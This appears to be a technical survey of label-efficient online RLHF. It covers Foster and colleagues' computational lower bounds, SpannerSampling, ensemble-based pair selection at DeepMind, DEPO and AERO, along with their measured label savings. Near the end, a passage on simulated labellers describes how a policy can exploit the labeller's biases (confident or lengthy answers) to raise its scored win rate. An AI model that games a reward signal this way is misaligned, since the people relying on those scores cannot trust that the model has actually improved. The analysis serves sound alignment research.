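Even with poor coverage, a learner can keep the number of labels low by generating many responses and requesting labels for only a few. If the learner in the example knows the rewards of A and B, only comparisons with C are useful. Estimating C's reward to a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 pairs from the reference policy, but only about 2,000 of them contain C and another response. Labeling only those would reduce the number of labels by 98%, but the learner would still have to generate all 100,000 pairs.

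Foster and colleagues proved that some such computational cost is unavoidable. They study policies of the form

π_θ(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β),

where φ(y) is a list of d features and ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ is their sum weighted by the parameters θ. This corresponds roughly to a language model in which only the last layer changes. The learner doesn't know the features in advance and discovers responses only by sampling. Let C_cov be the largest ratio of optimal to reference probability. For rewards with a range of 1 and sufficiently many features, any algorithm that doesn't request labels on a substantial share of all possible responses must generate at least about

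min(C_cov, exp(1/(2β)))

responses in the worst case. The proof hides one excellent response among a huge number of others. The learner can either sample from the reference policy until the response appears or search for parameters that make it likely, which takes exponentially many attempts when there are many features.

This lower bound on computation applies to XPO and every other method in this framework, however few labels they need. For online DPO, a similar expression is also a lower bound on the number of labels, because online DPO requests a label for every pair it generates. Deliberate exploration can remove the exponential factor from the number of labels, but not from the computation.

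Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, achieves this division. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and requests feedback on a pair only if the difference between its responses' features is sufficiently unlike those already labelled. The number of labels in this phase stays bounded however many pairs the algorithm generates, so more computation improves coverage without more labelling.

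In the next phase, the algorithm repeatedly fits a reward function and samples from a policy based on it. To sample, it uses *rejection sampling*, drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping each with a probability that increases with its estimated reward. If the labelled pairs contain too little information about a difference in reward, the algorithm treats the difference as zero. Without this rule, a mistaken estimate might make the number of draws impractically large.

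For ε below β, SpannerSampling needs about

R² · d² / (βε)

labels, up to logarithms, whatever the coverage. It therefore combines the 1/ε rate with deliberate exploration, and has no factor exponential in 1/β. Foster and colleagues state the result for numerical rewards but say that the algorithm extends readily to comparisons.

The number of generated responses is about C_cov · (R/β)² times the square of the number of labels. With C_cov = 72, R = 3, β = 0.5 and 10,000 labels, that is about 260 billion responses. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce this number. The final policy also relies on rejection sampling, so even after training, each answer takes about C_cov draws from the reference model, up to logarithmic factors.

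In general, changing the training loss can't achieve the same combination of few labels and manageable computation. XPO and online DPO sample all their responses from policies of the form above. Foster and colleagues show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm restricted in this way can keep both labels and computation low on every problem. They allow computation, but not the number of labels, to grow exponentially with 1/β.

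The proof encodes a hard logic puzzle in the features. Every policy of the permitted form almost always gives a useless response unless its parameters solve a large part of the puzzle. SpannerSampling avoids the puzzle by filtering responses from the reference model instead of searching for parameters that generate good ones. So although XPO needs few labels, it isn't always practical to run. Greedy sampling is easier to run, but its proven upper bound on the number of labels grows exponentially with 1/β. The puzzle is a worst case, and gradient descent may still minimise XPO's loss well on ordinary language tasks.

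Long responses increase the computation needed. If the optimal policy makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely as the reference model does, C_cov is about 10^30. Another algorithm from Foster and colleagues explores token by token, and its computation depends on the largest ratio for a single token, which is only 2 in this example. It can also explore in longer pieces, such as the lemmas of a proof. The algorithm requires the optimal policy to fit a simple formula at every token, and this doesn't follow from having a similarly simple formula for the reward of a complete response. Its guarantee also depends much more heavily on the other quantities, including the number of features and the target gap, and Foster and colleagues regard it as a proof of concept.

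## 2024–2026: label savings measured on language models

The bounds on the number of labels are usually too loose to predict how many a real system needs, so researchers also measure this in experiments. The largest reported savings come from a different kind of exploration than XPO's. The learner generates many responses to each prompt and uses an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained on the same labels, to choose which two the labeller should compare. A label helps correct the models when they disagree about a comparison, since some of them must be wrong, but it probably adds little when they agree.

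### First results with ensembles

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used labels to train a reward model and left the language model unchanged. Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the learner picked two for labelling. To answer a test prompt, the system generated 100 responses and returned the one with the highest estimated reward.

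The best rule for picking pairs was *double Thompson sampling*. It draws one of ten reward models at random and takes the response that model scores highest, then keeps drawing models until one scores a different response highest. With about 3,000 labels, this rule matched what random pairs achieved with 30,000. *Infomax*, which picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the ten models, did very well early on but later fell far behind. This is probably because it also uses labels on responses that earlier labels have already shown to be poor.

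In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the language model as well as an ensemble of reward models. Their algorithm, SEA, picks one response by Thompson sampling, then pairs it with the response for which the ensemble disagrees most about which of the two is better. The ensemble also labels some pairs itself, which gives the policy more training data without requesting more labels. When Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters were tested on summarising Reddit posts, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as online DPO with random pairs. A version that kept the language model fixed, as Dwaracherla's team had done, stopped improving once its reward models had converged.

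### Google DeepMind's four algorithms

Asghari and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2024 Gemini Nano study, tested the approach at a larger scale in March 2026. They trained the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects, with one label per prompt. They used another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The four algorithms differ mainly in how they produce the pairs for labelling.

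| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | Pair that the labeller compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The initial model throughout | Two random responses |
| Periodic RLHF | A model retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online RLHF | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | Two of 16 responses, at random |
| Information-directed exploration | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | The two of 16 responses whose predicted outcome varies most |

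Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000 labels. Both win rates are against the initial model, which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning.

### The small constant that prevents collapse

In both online algorithms, a reward model turns the labels into a training signal for the policy. Each response in a pair gets a signal equal to its predicted probability of winning minus one half. If the reward model gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, the signals are +0.23 and −0.23. Training raises or lowers the log-probability of each response in proportion to its signal.

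Earlier online algorithms of this kind improved and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results. Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive constant, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to every signal. With a constant of 0.02, signals of +0.23 and −0.23 become +0.25 and −0.21.

They show that the nudge works but don't explain why. If the responses were exact samples from the policy, the constant would have no effect on average, because probabilities must add up to one, so the policy can't make all its responses more likely. But the experiment samples only from the five most likely tokens at each step. The nudge therefore moves probability towards those tokens and away from unlikely ones, which may keep the policy from drifting into nonsense.

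### How 100 small networks choose a pair

The reward model has the same transformer as the language model, with a small network on top that converts its internal representation of a response into a score. To express uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues add an ensemble of 100 members, each made of two more small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. Training makes the members' scores similar on responses like those the labeller has compared, while the random networks keep their scores different on other responses. Because all 100 members share the transformer, the ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

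For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each ensemble member predicts the probability that one response beats the other, and the algorithm sends the labeller the pair for which these predictions have the highest variance. If all the members predict 50%, the variance is zero because they agree. If half predict 10% and half 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a label would be very informative.

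The rule also tends to avoid lopsided comparisons. If half the members estimate that two responses differ in reward by 6 and the other half estimate 7, their predicted outcomes are almost the same. If the estimates are instead 0 and 1, the variance of the predictions is about 22,000 times as large. The algorithm therefore tends to select even comparisons, like those SE-POPO is designed to create by updating its opponent.

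In the running example, C has a reference probability of 1%, so it appears in 2% of random pairs and 15% of batches of 16 responses. If the ensemble is unsure about C, nearly all of these batches can lead to a label for C, which is about 7.5 times as many labels as random pairs would give. For rarer responses the gain approaches 8 but cannot exceed it, because the algorithm, like the best-of-32 selection in the XSum test, can only choose among responses that the policy has written.

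In one of the paper's examples, the task is to say whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance is two ways of saying that it is positive, while the pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral". The team produced these examples with the ensemble's initial weights, before it had learned from any labels. At that stage, variance mostly reflects how differently the transformer represents two responses. Some of the saving might therefore come from avoiding near-duplicates, which a much simpler rule could also do. A useful control would always pick the two most dissimilar responses, but the study doesn't include one.

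### The gain from being online and the gain from choosing pairs

The tenfold saving comes from online learning and the choice of pairs together. Asghari and colleagues plot learning curves for all four algorithms and conclude that both bring enormous gains, but they quantify the saving only for the complete algorithm.

The comparison between online RLHF and information-directed exploration isolates the effect of choosing pairs fairly well, because the only other important difference is the small network on top of the reward model, and a similar network didn't improve the other algorithms. A similar comparison in SEA's experiments showed label savings of two to five times. If choosing pairs saved as much here, online learning would account for the remaining factor of two to five, but this is only a guess because the models, tasks and algorithms differ so much.

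The gain from online learning is harder to isolate because the online algorithm also trains the policy more intensively. For each label, it generates 32 responses and computes eight training signals, many of them for the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. Offline RLHF generates four responses and computes two signals per label, and it doesn't use the nudge. The team tuned all four algorithms by trial and error, so adding the nudge and the extra responses and signals to offline RLHF may not have helped, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

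Periodic RLHF would be the more realistic baseline for a developer who can collect labels several times. At 20,000 labels, however, it has not yet retrained its model, so the headline comparison does not test periodic retraining.

### Where the thousandfold gain comes from

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion. For each algorithm, they fit the curve

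w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b),

where w is the win rate after n labels, and a and b are fitted constants. The exponent b determines how quickly the win rate approaches 100%. Setting the two curves equal shows how many offline labels N match n labels of the efficient algorithm:

N = a_off · (n/a_eff)^(b_eff/b_off).

The gain N/n therefore grows like n raised to the power b_eff/b_off − 1. If the exponents were equal, the gain would stay at 10 at any number of labels. A rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million requires b_eff to be about 2.2 times b_off, so that each doubling of the labels multiplies the gain by about 2.3.

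The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. If the gain is tenfold at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230-fold at 1 million labels, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500-fold. The projection also assumes that the offline curve holds up to 1 billion labels, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment.

The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving depends on a curve that nobody has tested at that scale. The formula assumes that both algorithms approach a win rate of 100%. If offline RLHF levelled off earlier, it might never match the efficient algorithm, however many labels it used, and the gain would be infinite. If the efficient algorithm levelled off, its gain would shrink with every additional label. In the earlier experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, all the learning curves appeared to level off, which they attributed to the reward model's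 limited capacity.

Other researchers can't easily check either figure. Asghari and colleagues write that they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce their results. Their prompts come from an internal collection, and they do not report the size of the nudge or the weight of the KL penalty.

### DEPO: a bonus based on past comparisons

XPO and POPO (the core of SE-POPO) lower the probability of responses the learner has already sampled, whether it has many or few labels on similar comparisons. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) designed DEPO to treat these two cases differently.

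DEPO represents each response as a vector by averaging the initial model's internal activations over the tokens and compressing the result to 512 numbers. A comparison's vector ψ is the difference between the vectors of its two responses. The algorithm records past comparisons in the matrix

V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ a small constant. The uncertainty about a new comparison is √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ). With λ = 1, a comparison of length 1 in an entirely new direction has an uncertainty of 1. After 99 comparisons in the same direction, the uncertainty falls to 0.1, but it is still 1 in every perpendicular direction.

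The practical algorithm adds this uncertainty, multiplied by a scaling factor, to the expression inside POPO's sigmoid. The bonus becomes

α · σ(−β · log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) + b),

where b is the scaled uncertainty. The paper prints this formula without the first minus sign, but its own derivation requires one. Because b doesn't depend on the policy, it affects training only through the slope of the sigmoid. For a response about as likely as under the reference policy, a large b makes the slope flatter, so training lowers the response's probability less. DEPO is thus supposed to avoid abandoning responses about which it knows little.

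This effect is tiny at the settings used in the experiments. The scaling factor makes b about 0.02 for a typical past comparison, which changes the sigmoid's slope by at most about 2%. A comparison ten times as uncertain would change the slope by at most about 20%. The uncertainty term therefore probably doesn't explain much of DEPO's lead over POPO.

The theory gives it little support either. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the comparisons cover all d directions well, the exploration part of the regret grows like √(d·T/γ) instead of d·√T, where γ is a lower limit on the average squared length of ψ along any direction. Because ψ has a length of at most 1, its squared components along the d directions add up to at most 1, so γ cannot exceed 1/d. Even when γ equals 1/d, √(d·T/γ) equals d·√T, so the new bound can improve on the old one by at most logarithmic factors.

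The main experiment repeats the SE-POPO design, with a Llama-3-8B model, three iterations and a reward model as the labeller. The next table shows the final win rates and the results of a separate test on programming problems. In that test, the preferred program was the one that passed more test cases, and the scores are the percentages of held-out problems the models solved at the first attempt.

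| Method | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Easy programs | Medium programs | Hard programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 | 91.2 | 36.1 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 72.9 | 91.6 | 38.2 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 73.2 | 92.4 | 40.1 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 92.8 | 41.6 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO scored best on all of these tests, though not on every benchmark in the paper. On held-out prompts, it led POPO by 0.9 points, with reported uncertainties of about half a point for each method. Its lead was larger on easy and medium programming problems, where results don't depend on a reward model's scores.

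All the methods went through the same three iterations, so the study does not measure label savings directly, but its intermediate results give an upper bound. DEPO's win rate on held-out prompts was 68.9% after two iterations, below the 72.5% that DPO reached after three. If every iteration uses the same number of labels, DEPO saved less than a third of the labels.

### AERO: sending only some prompts to the labeller

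The DeepMind algorithm requests a label for every prompt. SEA's ensemble does a fixed share of the labelling, regardless of how certain it is about a particular prompt. The algorithm in *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) sends a prompt to the labeller only if its reward models disagree enough about it. These imperfect models label the rest.

For each prompt, the policy generates 20 responses, and each of 20 reward models selects the one it scores highest. AERO measures disagreement by the entropy of these selections, which is 0 if all the models select the same response and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. AERO then uses Otsu's method, a standard statistical procedure, to find the threshold that best separates high entropies from low ones in each batch of 128 prompts.

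Prompts above the threshold go to the labeller, with pairs chosen much as in SEA. For the others, AERO picks the pair on which the ensemble is most confident and uses the ensemble's average prediction as the label. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the reward models train only on the labeller's, which keeps their own errors out of their training data. The labeller receives every prompt in the first eight batches because the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are still too unreliable to use.

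Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with online DPO, SEA and COPO. They had to adapt COPO, the count-based method of Bai and colleagues, to their setting. The Skywork reward model provided the labels for all four methods. The table gives the final length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, with the number of labels in brackets.

| Model | Online DPO | COPO | SEA | AERO |
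|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 12.5% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 38.9% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO did at least as well as SEA with 30% to 40% fewer labels. The saving can look much larger when AERO is compared with online DPO at equal performance. On Llama-3-8B, AERO reached 40.6% with 6,600 labels, about a sixth of the number online DPO needed to reach 40.5%. On Qwen, AERO scored 13.6% with 6,800 labels, a higher score than online DPO achieved with 64,000.

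Such ratios are unreliable when learning curves are nearly flat. Online DPO's score on Qwen rose by only 1.4 points between 12,800 and 64,000 labels, so a small change in the score can change the apparent saving severalfold. The intermediate scores also come from single runs. On Arena-Hard, the final Llama-3-8B models were hard to tell apart. After correction for length and formatting, AERO scored 17.2, online DPO 17.7 and the initial model 17.0.

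An ablation supports using disagreement to choose prompts. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the labeller at random, the model performed worse for the same number of labels with all three random seeds. AERO's disagreement threshold seems much less successful. It sent about 46% of prompts to the labeller, and the model beat its initial version 63.8% to 64.6% of the time after about 27,000 labels. In a single run that sent only the 15% of prompts with the most disagreement, the win rate was 66.2% after 10,400 labels.

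The ensemble's labels matched the labeller's in only 76.4% of 6,381 comparisons, even though AERO had picked prompts with little disagreement and the pairs on which the ensemble was most confident. In the Llama-3.2-1B runs, the ensemble supplied about 55% of the policy's training labels, so roughly one training label in eight contradicted the labeller. The policy still learned well, so an imperfect reward model can be useful as a labeller if more reliable labels correct it where it is uncertain. But an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share, and their agreement then leads AERO to train on that error.

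AERO also uses more computation to save labels. The three Llama-3.2-1B runs generated ten times as many responses as online DPO and took about 160 GPU-hours instead of 67. This is worthwhile if labels come from paid experts, but not if they come from a cheap automatic judge.

### Conflicting rankings

The experiments give conflicting results on how to choose pairs. In Dwaracherla's study, double Thompson sampling clearly beat infomax. Liu and colleagues compared nearly the same rules and found that infomax improved the final model faster, while SEA's combination of the two did best. Asghari and colleagues later used an infomax rule but did not report a comparison with Thompson sampling.

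Part of the explanation may be that the labels serve different purposes. With a fixed language model, the reward model only has to identify the best of 100 responses, so comparing likely winners makes sense. DPO also needs contrast between the two responses, and Liu and colleagues point out that two similarly good ones give it a weak training signal. Their results also depended on whether the quality of the responses shown during training mattered, as it would with users of a live chatbot. When it did, double Thompson sampling was best and infomax was worst.

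XPO's ranking also varies between experiments. It did slightly better than DPO in the experiments with SE-POPO and DEPO, which used three large batches of labels. When Liu and colleagues updated the policy continuously, XPO helped slightly at 1 billion parameters but did worse than online DPO for the larger models. Another active method, APL, saved many labels for the smallest model but almost none at 6.9 billion parameters. DEPO and AERO have not been compared with each other, and neither study includes the DeepMind algorithm.

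Researchers also disagree on whether the learner needs a separate reward model to train its policy. Asghari and colleagues found that methods which update the policy directly from labels performed better than offline RLHF but worse than their online algorithm. SEA, DEPO and AERO train the policy with DPO, although SEA and AERO use reward models to choose and label pairs.

### Simulated labellers

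None of these five studies collected labels from people.

| Study | Source of the labels | Judge of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Reward model based on Gemini Pro | The same reward model |
| Liu and colleagues | Skywork reward model, and GPT-4o mini in one test | The labeller |
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same reward model |
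| Zhang and colleagues | Reward model based on Llama-3-8B, and test cases for programs | The same reward model, public benchmarks and test cases |
| Singhal and colleagues | Skywork reward model | The same reward model, and GPT-4 models on public benchmarks |

Simulation makes it practical to run many algorithms on hundreds of thousands of comparisons, with the same labeller for each. The two Google studies deliberately used labellers much larger than the learner, so that the learner couldn't easily reproduce their preferences. But when the labeller also judges the result, as in the XSum test, answers that fit its biases are scored as better. If the simulator overrates confident or lengthy answers, an efficient learner picks up this bias sooner, and its win rate rises. The simulator in Dwaracherla's study matched people's preferences on about 75% of held-out comparisons. Some of the mismatch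 is unavoidable, since people also disagree with each other, but the rest could be simulator errors that the policy can learn. Asghari and colleagues give no such figure for their simulator.

The simulators also make different kinds of mistakes than people do. Both Google simulators draw their choices at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so the learner's assumption about preferences is exactly right. Skywork always gives the same answer to the same comparison. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o mini, whose answers were less consistent, the learning curves became noisier and the rankings changed. APL had clearly beaten online DPO at the same model size under the Skywork labeller, but with GPT-4o mini it started fast and finished behind online DPO.

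Random errors by people would not necessarily reduce the relative saving. If a labeller gives the wrong answer to 10% of evenly matched comparisons at random, each label carries about 64% as much information as an error-free one, but this affects all algorithms equally. Active algorithms would lose more if the comparisons they select were also harder for people. With an error rate of 30% on selected pairs and 10% on random ones, a selected label carries 16% as much information as an error-free one, compared with 64% for a random label, so choosing pairs loses three quarters of its advantage. Selected pairs could also be easier to judge, since people may find it easier to compare responses that differ clearly in meaning, like "positive" and "Neutral", than near-duplicates.

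Online learning with people also takes longer. The DeepMind algorithm updates its models after every 64 labels, so collecting 20,000 labels takes more than 300 rounds, and each round has to wait for people to finish their comparisons. A simulator returns labels almost immediately, so the experiments do not measure this delay.
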